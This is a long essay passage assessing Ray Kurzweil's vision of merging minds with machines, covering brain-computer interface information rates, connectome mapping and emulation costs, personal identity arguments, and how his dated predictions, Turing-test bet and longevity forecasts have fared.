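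The published replies have weakened parts of the argument. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, had already found that people following a moving target process information faster as the task gets harder. This is evidence against a fixed limit, though it doesn't show that people could go hundreds of times faster. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) of The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are what people would mostly use a link to AI for.

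Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, replied in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a slow message can still require a detailed recording. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the number is only a few characters long. He also argues that experience involves far more than decisions. In a game where a player throws a ball left for a cat and right for a dog, each throw conveys one bit, but telling a robot "left" or "right" would convey the same bit without the enjoyment of playing. Angle sells high-capacity implants, but both points are sound. They justify using more electrodes to restore movement and sight, but they don't show that people could think or communicate faster.

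Zheng and Meister's measurements also can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts this possibility but doubts that reading such a stream would help much. A BCI might detect a word someone is only considering, or an action they are about to cancel. The person would still have to choose what to say and confirm it, which takes time. The password in the inner-speech study is a simple example of this confirmation step.

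Kurzweil has a better reply, because his extended neocortex wouldn't have to work through deliberate messages. Parts of the brain exchange far more than 10 bits per second. About 200 million nerve fibres connect its two halves, and Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, so these fibres might carry around 2 billion bits per second. An artificial cortex with a similar connection could take part in perception and memory before information reached the bottleneck. Matching the number of fibres would take about 18 doublings from 1,000 channels, or roughly 90 years at one doubling every five years.

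Even that link might not make the person's own decisions faster. Zheng and Meister point out that people seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time, for reasons nobody understands. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get past the limit. In that case the artificial part would have to do most of the thinking, while the person chose among its results at about 10 bits per second.

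### Writing to the brain

Sending information into the brain is harder than reading it out. A decoder can learn from examples what a person's brain activity means, and it can combine signals from many neurons so that some errors cancel out. A device that sends information in has to produce activity that the brain can interpret, but a pulse of current activates many cells around an electrode at once, including fibres that are only passing through.

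Writing information into the nervous system works best outside the brain, where the wiring is simpler. Cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received, use about 12 to 22 electrodes to stimulate the auditory nerve, whose fibres are arranged by pitch. *What limits the performance of current invasive brain machine interfaces?*, a 2014 review, estimates that users take in speech at about 10 bits per second. A few well-placed electrodes are therefore enough to reach the rate that Zheng and Meister give for the whole person.

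Restoring sight has been harder. Zheng and Meister call retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful" because everyone who received one remained legally blind. In a more hopeful trial, published in 2025, doctors placed a 378-pixel chip under the retina in people who had lost their central vision to age-related disease. After a year, 26 of the 32 people still in the trial could see meaningfully better, and most used the device to read letters or words at home. They had to wear glasses with a camera that enlarged the text, and their vision was still far from normal.

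Implants in the brain itself are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page listed its studies of device control and speech as active, but its study of vision as "upcoming". The company had tested a visual implant in a blind cat. Touch is further along than vision. In a 2021 study, a paralysed man used a BCI to move objects with a robotic arm while electrodes in his brain gave him a sense of touch in his hand. With this feedback, his typical time for the task fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

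Experiments in mice show the gap between reading and writing more directly. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a method in which researchers place living neurons on the brain's surface, where they grow connections down into it, instead of pushing wires in. Researchers can then read from the added neurons, which light up when they fire, or write to them by using light to switch them on. In the reading test, eleven mice learned to control a sound with these neurons and, as a group, did better than chance by the third day. In the writing test, only three of seven mice reached the target, after an average of 21 days. According to the patent, the others failed because too few cells took up the gene that makes them respond to light, so better genetic methods might narrow the gap.

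Writing information into the brain could bring a larger benefit than reading it out. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who learned at top speed day and night for 100 years would take in about 30 billion bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. A link writing a million bits per second would deliver that much in a little over eight hours. But the brain stores what it learns in the strengths of about 100 trillion connections, which are arranged differently in each person, and nobody knows which ones to change to add a given fact.

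Physical skills are also hard to transfer. Jiang points out that a pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying it into someone else wouldn't enable them to play. Stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still have to practise.

Kurzweil's plan avoids some of this by leaving the extra knowledge in the cloud, but the brain would still have to learn what the incoming signals meant. People who get a cochlear implant often need months of practice to understand speech well, even if they lost their hearing as adults and already knew the language.

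## Scanning, copying and replacing a brain

Copying or replacing a brain would avoid a slow link between brain and computer, because all the thinking would happen inside the machine. This requires whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain's structure and running it as a computer model.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style, but if you asked it about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

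With today's methods, making an emulation takes six steps:

1. Technicians preserve the dead animal's brain with chemicals and remove it.
2. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses, the points where neurons connect.
3. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
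4. Researchers work out what each connection does, such as whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how strongly. For this they need recordings from living brains.
5. They build the model and run it, often with a virtual body.
6. They check its activity and behaviour against those of the real animal.

The scan destroys the brain, but in 2001 Kurzweil expected that by about 2030 nanobots would be able to scan a brain from inside its capillaries, which would leave the original alive.

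### How much researchers have mapped

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped down to the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain |
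| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain |

In October 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring diagram of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026, an international consortium published a diagram of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). The male diagram took 44 years of human labour. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still attached to the brain, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

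Another fly map, published in June 2026, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. The map challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. If people are at all similar, an emulated human brain would also need a good model of a body. Kurzweil agrees that a copied mind would need a body, and expects that it would otherwise "quickly get depressed".

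The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex mapped in work published in 2025 has almost as many neurons as a fly's brain, about 120,000, but roughly ten times as many synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the mouse brain. Small blocks cut off many connections, because neurons can extend far beyond them. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue* reports the longest neuron yet measured in a mouse, which researchers found while studying a small cluster of cells in the brainstem.

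*最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026) reports the most detailed map so far of the mouse's motor cortex, which controls movement. The researchers analysed 547 experiments that traced where signals go, and found 16 distinct areas. The map shows routes between regions but not the synapses an emulation needs.

In the human sample, people have fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that "we will be in a position" to map every neuron and synapse in the human brain by the third decade of the century, which ends in 2030. To go from one cubic millimetre to the whole brain by then, researchers would need to double the mapped volume about every ten weeks. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

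Kurzweil also wanted to use brain maps as a source of software for AI. He pointed out that this wouldn't require copying every connection, because the genome that specifies the brain's initial design holds only about 100 million bytes once you remove the repetition. This shortcut can't copy a person, because their memories are in details that the genome doesn't specify. AI has since advanced with very little help from brain maps.

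### What a map costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the first worm cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. By these estimates, the cost has halved about every five years since 1986. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their findings, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would require the cost to halve every nine months. It also sets budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human.

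| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Cost at $1 per neuron | $70 million | $86 billion |
| Within budget if the cost halves at the pace since 1986 | about 2040 | about 2059 |
| Within budget if the cost reaches $1 in 2030 | about 2027 | about 2030 |

These dates assume that a mammal's neurons cost no more to map than a zebrafish larva's, but a mammal's neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the map of each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours at that rate, or a year's work for 150 million people.

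AI is quickly reducing this work. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 new software had cut the main errors by a factor of ten or more, and that proofreading small blocks of mammalian brain cost about as much as imaging them. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to $400–600 million. This fits Kurzweil's argument well, since better computing is speeding up another technology.

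Better software doesn't make the microscopes much faster, though. The Wellcome estimate is that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times as large, so imaging one in the same time would take about 60,000 microscopes. Another method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. Researchers have used it to image whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, though not yet in enough detail to trace the wiring.

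Running a brain model looks easier than mapping the brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web version of the report, estimates that simulating a simplified human brain would need 1–3 million gigabytes of memory and about 10^19 calculations per second, which is 500 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain. The chips in the largest AI data centres together have roughly that capacity, but moving data between them fast enough would be difficult.

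### What the wiring leaves out

A wiring map shows which neurons connect and at how many points. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) lists some of what the map leaves out, including the exact strength of each synapse, how long signals take to cross it, and each neuron's electrical properties. The map also leaves out the chemicals that spread through the brain and change how whole circuits respond. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore behave differently.

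The simplest way to fill these gaps is to assume that all neurons and synapses are alike. Philip Shiu and colleagues did this in 2024 for the whole fly brain. In their model, the input to neuron *i* is

input = w × (A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + A₃s₃ + …)

where A₁ is the number of synapses it receives from neuron 1, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory, and s₁ is 1 when neuron 1 fires and 0 when it doesn't. The constant w is the same for the whole brain, and the researchers set it by trial and error. Inputs add up and gradually leak away, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, as it does in a real fly.

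This is good evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour, but flies are a favourable case. As Mineault notes, their wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what they do, while the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. A person's memories probably lie partly in the strengths of their synapses, but Shiu's model treats all synapses as equally strong. Electron microscope images show a synapse's size, which is a rough guide to its strength, but very little about its molecules.

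The worm C. elegans shows how hard the remaining steps are. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. They can now reproduce some of its behaviours in a virtual body, but they still can't infer from the wiring what each part does. Nobody has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once.

Even an emulation that gets most of the wiring right could behave differently from the original animal. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, only 12% of the neurons in a male fly's brain are wired differently from a female's, yet the two sexes respond to the same stimuli in very different ways.

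Recording a human brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure. Researchers can take years to image preserved tissue, but they can only record activity while the brain is alive. The largest recordings cover about 1% of a mouse's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest studying worms, fish and flies to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, then applying the same rules to mammals. Nobody knows yet whether those rules will work in mammals.

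### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and released a video of the virtual fly moving. Neuroscientists asked for better evidence. A real fly keeps track of its direction with a ring of neurons, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that critics wanted to know whether the model did this too, and how its brain controlled the legs when the model seemed to have no nerve cord. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed standards of success in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

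Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx*, in which they connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. The body sent sensory signals to the worm model, and a separate neural network learned by trial and error to turn the model's output into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. The team calls the combined model "biologically meaningless" because it reveals nothing about either animal.

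A realistic video is therefore almost no evidence that a model works like the animal's brain. Mineault makes a similar point about the virtual flies that appeared to play video games in demonstrations after the male fly's wiring was released. One had been trained on a single track of the game *Beat Saber* and couldn't play any others. A better test is to switch off the same neurons in the model and in a living fly and see whether both change in the same way.

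The same difficulty would be worse with a copied person. Family and friends would judge the copy mostly by how it talked, and a language model trained on enough of the person's letters and recordings might convince them too. Surgeons couldn't check the copy by switching off thousands of neurons in the original, especially if the scan had destroyed it.

### Kurzweil's puzzle

Kurzweil isn't sure that he would survive as the copy, even if it were perfect. He explains why with a thought experiment that appears in both the 2001 essay and his later selection of essays.

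Ray Kurzweil imagines that someone scans him while he sleeps and runs the copy on a computer. The copy remembers growing up in Queens and insists that he is Ray Kurzweil. In the morning, the engineers tell the original that he is no longer needed. He objects that he is still there, which means the copy must be someone else. Destroying the original wouldn't change who the copy is, so Kurzweil concludes that being copied and then destroyed would be death.

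Now suppose surgeons replace his neurons a few at a time with artificial ones that do the same job. After each operation he feels like himself, and his friends agree. But at the end there is an artificial brain and no biological one, just as if the engineers had copied him and destroyed the original. He concludes that gradual replacement would kill him too, though nobody would notice when. He also points out, without resolving the puzzle, that the body replaces its own particles all the time, so by the same reasoning everyone is constantly dying.

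His biology is partly wrong, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime and keep the same DNA, but this doesn't affect the puzzle. The weakest step is the claim that two processes with the same result must have the same outcome for the person. Suppose one chess club replaces its members one by one over fifty years, and another disbands on the day strangers found a club with the same name and rules. The resulting clubs could be identical, but most people would say that only the first club survived.

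Which step you reject depends on what you think makes someone the same person over time.

| What matters | Copied, original alive | Copied, original destroyed | Replaced bit by bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same living brain | Copy is someone else | Death | Death |
| The same pattern | Both have an equal claim | Survival | Survival |
| Gradual, unbroken change | Copy is someone else | Doubtful | Survival |
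| Psychological links | Links hold with both | About as good as survival | About as good as survival |

Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it flows past a rock. The pattern persists while the water changes. If people are patterns, a good enough copy is the same person. He suggests that the copy would have to be as close to the original as the original is to himself a minute earlier. That is a sensible standard, but nobody knows how to measure it.

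The pattern view runs into trouble when there are two copies. If the original is the same person as copy A and also the same person as copy B, then A and B must be the same person. But they are in different places and soon have different memories, so they are two people. Someone who holds the pattern view can reply that a pattern, like a novel, can exist in many places at once. That makes sense for a novel, but it's hard to say that two copies are one person when one is in pain and the other isn't.

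In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a person's brain each month for 100 months. It seems clear that the person survives each operation, and if each one leaves the same person, then the person at the end is the one who started. Chalmers is fairly confident that the person would survive the whole process, and he calls gradual uploading the safest kind.

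An opponent could say that the loss at each step is too small to notice, just as taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. Chalmers's argument also raises the question of whether someone who survives replacement over 100 months would also survive it over 100 hours or 100 seconds. If speed doesn't matter, a very fast replacement resembles destructive copying, and a person might survive copying too. Chalmers is less sure about that case.

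Engineers are much further from replacing a brain gradually than from scanning one. Kurzweil cites a San Diego experiment in which artificial neurons joined a circuit of spiny lobster neurons and the mixed circuit behaved like a natural one, which shows that replacement can work on a tiny scale. In a human brain, each artificial neuron would have to take over about a thousand connections, by Kurzweil's count, and keep changing them as the person learned. Kurzweil also says that implants for Parkinson's disease replace the neurons the disease destroys, but the implants only send electrical pulses that make the remaining circuits work better. Chalmers trusts gradual replacement more than destructive scanning, the method engineers are closest to achieving.

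In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a different body, and both patients waking up with the person's memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, most people would say that the person had survived, and it would be odd if the second success turned this into death. But the person can't be identical to both patients, so Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival. He thought that psychological links, such as memory and character, matter instead.

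Derek Parfit thought that what matters is that someone in the future has the right psychological links with you. In his terms, connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out a plan. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness, which requires at least half as many direct links from one day to the next as people normally have. On this view, being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival.

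Parfit's view removes the problem of two copies, because a person can have psychological links to both. It's less convincing to an original who wakes up beside his copy and learns he has a few days to live. Parfit thought the original should find some comfort in the copy's future, but most people would still be afraid of dying.

### Changing too much

Kurzweil expects the merger to make the mind vastly more capable, not only to copy or replace it. The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks this is dangerous even if the hardware works perfectly. Fortune quotes her warning, "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you." People who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it, because the successor would remember being them and feel that nothing had gone wrong.

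Parfit's two measures show how this could happen. Suppose an enhanced person keeps 99.9% of their memories, aims and traits each day and replaces the rest. Each day they are almost exactly the person they were the day before, so continuity never breaks. But after ten years, they have kept less than 3% of what they started with, so they have almost no direct connection with their old self.

Growing up also changes people enormously, yet few would say that their toddler self has died. So gradual change alone can't amount to death. But children grow into roughly the same kind of adults as earlier generations did, while Kurzweil forecasts a millionfold expansion of intelligence by 2045. On the pattern view, he has more reason to worry about that expansion than about the change from neurons to chips, since a faithful replacement would at least preserve the pattern.

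Kurzweil told Fortune that people have always expanded how they think, and that this is "the definition of humans". This may be a good reason to call the merged civilisation human, but it doesn't address Schneider's objection, because humanity could continue even if none of the people who merged survived.

### Whether anyone is there

An emulation could be conscious without being the person whose brain was scanned. It might be a new person with copies of that person's memories, much as your identical twin is conscious but isn't you. It could also act exactly like the original person but feel nothing.

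For an emulation to be conscious, consciousness would have to depend on how a brain's parts work together, not on what they are made of. Chalmers defended this idea in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), again by imagining surgeons replacing neurons one by one with chips. If chips couldn't support consciousness, the patient's experience would fade or suddenly disappear along the way. But the chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the patient would go on saying colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it very implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that the experience would probably stay the same.

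However, the patient's reports can't confirm this, because the chips' design guarantees that the patient will say the same things whether or not the experience has changed. Moravec's robot surgeon, which lets the patient switch between a layer of brain and its replacement, has the same weakness as a test. If the patient notices no difference, this shows that the replacement does the same job, but the experience could still have changed.

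Some theories of consciousness imply that whether an artificial brain is conscious depends on its hardware. According to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On this view, an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation of a brain would have almost no consciousness, because its chips are wired so differently from a brain. Artificial neurons with the same physical connections as real ones could have as much as a brain does. If the theory is right, gradually replacing neurons could preserve consciousness while scanning and emulation lost it, even if the two results behaved identically. Many neuroscientists reject the theory.

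Kurzweil accepts that no objective test can settle whether a machine is conscious. He still expects people to believe that machines are conscious, because the machines will be clever and will have all the right emotional cues. He calls this a political prediction, not a philosophical argument.

Even a reliable test of consciousness wouldn't settle who had survived. If it showed that two copies of Kurzweil were both conscious, they would still disagree about which of them was Kurzweil, and a more detailed scan of either brain wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

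## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have fared

The dates Kurzweil set for many of his earlier predictions have passed, though nobody can test his forecast of a merger yet. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and several people have graded its predictions for 2009 and 2019.

### The scores

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in one of his books. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% that his admirers often quote. In an earlier count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and scored 94%.

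In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements for independent volunteers to judge. Nine volunteers rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false, and anything that had come true by 2011 counted. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, from the site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings, but the organisers didn't give them the statements in random order.

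In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. In *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was. According to Slashdot, 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "undecided", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". Some of the drop in accuracy since 2009 may come from a stricter deadline, because this time a prediction had to be true in 2019 itself.

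The programmer Dan Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions in 2022, counted near misses as misses, and found 7% correct.

| Who scored | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% | – |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
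| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | – |

Luu also objects to adding up the volunteers' ratings, since some people skipped statements. If you average the ratings for each 2019 statement instead, 3 of the 105 round to "true" and 32 to "false". But averaging pushes scores towards the middle, so a statement that 80% of people call true and 20% call false comes out as "weakly true". And 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement, so the totals fairly reflect what a typical volunteer thought. By either method, false predictions for 2019 far outnumber true ones.

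### How wording changes the score

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct. His evidence includes phones in shirt pockets, iPods clipped to sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. If a computer in a pocket counts as embedded in clothing, the prediction is true, but few readers in 1999 would have understood it that way.

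Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct, counting the printer on a person's desk as one of the computers, and added that multi-core processors would soon take the total past a dozen.

Splitting a prediction can affect its score as much as interpreting it. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, which scores 50% if the halves count as two predictions and zero if they count as one. The second half was also much easier to get right, because it predicted no change. The statement that volunteers rated truest in the 2019 list, that the human underclass would still be an issue, also predicted no change.

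A percentage score means little unless you know how hard the predictions were. A score of 30% on bold predictions could be more impressive than 86% on obvious ones. Nobody recorded what other well-informed people expected in 1999, so there is no good baseline for judging the difficulty of Kurzweil's predictions.

Kurzweil's "essentially correct" category covers predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two. He defends it by saying that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. This is a reasonable defence of his general vision but a weaker one of his dates, because he says in the same review that he took up forecasting to time his own inventions, and that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong.

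### Software did better than hardware and medicine

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil's software predictions had held up much better than those about hardware and biology. Speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks had arrived or nearly arrived by 2020, and the commenter doubted that anyone extending the trends of 1999 would have expected them.

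Kurzweil's hardware predictions for 2019 included carbon-nanotube circuits and a $1,000 computer that matched the brain, neither of which anyone sells yet. His predictions about virtual reality did worst, with five that every volunteer rater judged completely false, including one of a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. No prediction on any other subject was unanimously rated completely false.

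Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would pass one hundred by 2019. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) gives the actual US figure as 78.9 years.

This pattern is consistent with measurements showing that information technologies improve faster than others. By 2010, Kurzweil had narrowed his claim, writing that the law of accelerating returns applies only to information technologies. But he considered medicine to have just become one, so its slow progress still counts against his claim.

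Luu argues that Kurzweil went wrong by extending curves without asking what produced them. Around 2000, engineers already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and universities taught this to undergraduates. Luu's argument explains the hardware misses well, but not why the software predictions did better, since Kurzweil made them in much the same way.

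### How late the late predictions are

Some predictions that were false or barely true in 2019 have since come true. The first two in the table appear in *Some of Kurzweil’s predictions in 1999 about 2019*. The dates are approximate.

| Predicted for 2019 | When it happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| People form relationships with automated companions, teachers and lovers | A few people by 2019, millions by 2023 | 4 years |
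| People talk to computers in natural two-way conversation | 2024 | 5 years |
| Computer artists emerge in all the arts, and people take them seriously | 2022 for pictures, 2025 for music | 3–6 years |
| Neural networks use most of the world's computing power | Probably 2025 | 6 years |

Kurzweil gets credit in the second row for only part of what he wrote. He expected speech and gestures to account for most use of computers, but people still mostly type and tap. He also predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, which came true for many people in 2020, but only because of the pandemic.

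The typical delay in the table is about five years. This understates how late Kurzweil's predictions have been, because a prediction for 2019 that has come true by 2026 can't be more than seven years late. Most of the predictions that volunteers judged false still seem to be false, so the typical delay for the whole list is probably longer than seven years, and some predictions may never come true.

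At least one prediction came true early. Kurzweil expected computers to have read all available human literature by 2029. By about 2023, AI companies had trained models on much of the public internet and large collections of books, though not on everything ever written. Applying the same correction to all his dates, such as adding ten years, would therefore make some of his software forecasts less accurate.

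### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

The rules, in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are strict. Three judges each spend two hours exchanging text messages with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. The judges can't use AI to help them, and all the candidates may lie about themselves. The computer has to pass two tests:

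- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

A computer could fail the second test through bad luck even if the judges couldn't tell it from the people at all. It would finish in the top two of four only about half the time, or a little more because ties count in its favour. The rules reduce this risk by requiring at least three trials in each session. They also allow sessions before the final one in 2029, but whoever calls an early session has to pay for it.

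Machines have already passed much easier tests. In 2014, the organisers of one contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil was unimpressed and published a transcript of his own chat with it. He expected many dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

The best-known result since then came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat with a person and an AI model at the same time. A comment on the forecasting page *AGI When?* reports that the judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, rather than the real person, 73% of the time. But the chats lasted five minutes and the judges weren't experts. Kapor's judges would have two hours with each candidate, which they could use to look for signs of a machine, such as knowing too much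 or answering every question in the same style.

Forecasters answering Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, have given a machine an 85% chance of passing the bet's test in time. On the same site, the median date for a machine to pass a similar long test with well-informed judges was May 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds of success before 2030. The two questions have different rules, but the gap suggests that 85% may be too high.

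If a machine passes in 2033, Kurzweil will lose the bet, but he has said he would still regard his forecast as essentially correct.

### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil also expects medicine to reach what he and others call longevity escape velocity, the point at which each year of progress adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy. People who stayed healthy until then could, on average, keep postponing death.

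In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year annually "within ten years". Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, where much of it came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for passing one year annually to 2029, and in a 2025 lecture at MIT he put it at about 2032. His forecast moved back about 21 years between 2001 and 2025, though more slowly after 2016.

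Kurzweil says he means the years a person has left, not life expectancy at birth. Americans aged 65 could expect to live about 17.6 more years in 2000 and 19.7 in 2024. That is a gain of about one month a year, so the rate would have to increase about twelvefold to reach a gain of one year per year.

This change would require death rates to fall much faster than they have recently. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, or about 9% a year. To cancel out this rise, medicine would have to cut the risk at every age by about 8% every year. The recent American gain corresponds to a cut of less than 1% a year.

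Life expectancy has been rising more slowly in the countries where people live longest. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States, in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024). Life expectancy at birth rose by an average of 6.5 years between 1990 and 2019, but in most of these places the yearly gain had fallen below 0.2 years by the 2010s. Olshansky and his colleagues think no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. In the United States, life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, only a tenth of a year higher than in 2014.

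Olshansky's team says its forecast assumes that nobody finds a way to slow ageing itself. Kurzweil expects AI to find one, so past trends can't refute him. But a treatment that worked would need years of trials in people, and showing that it extended their lives would take even longer. Escape velocity could arrive by 2032 only if suitable treatments were already in trials and worked far better than any before them.

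### Whether forecasters predict their own rescue

Some critics suspect that people forecast such breakthroughs for just before they expect to die. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT gave a talk about colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds. She found that the dates they predicted matched the years they would turn seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

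The original evidence is thin. Kelly writes in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* that Maes didn't keep her data. When he collected predictions of the singularity himself, about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even assuming, generously, that everyone lives to 100.

A larger data set doesn't show the pattern for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the expected death. That is not much more than the roughly 17% there would be if the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it.

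*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that a spreadsheet mistake produced Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. But another analysis supports their separate finding that people don't tend to predict AI just before their own deaths. If they did, older forecasters should expect AI much sooner than younger ones. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found almost no relationship between age and the predicted wait, with a correlation of −0.017.

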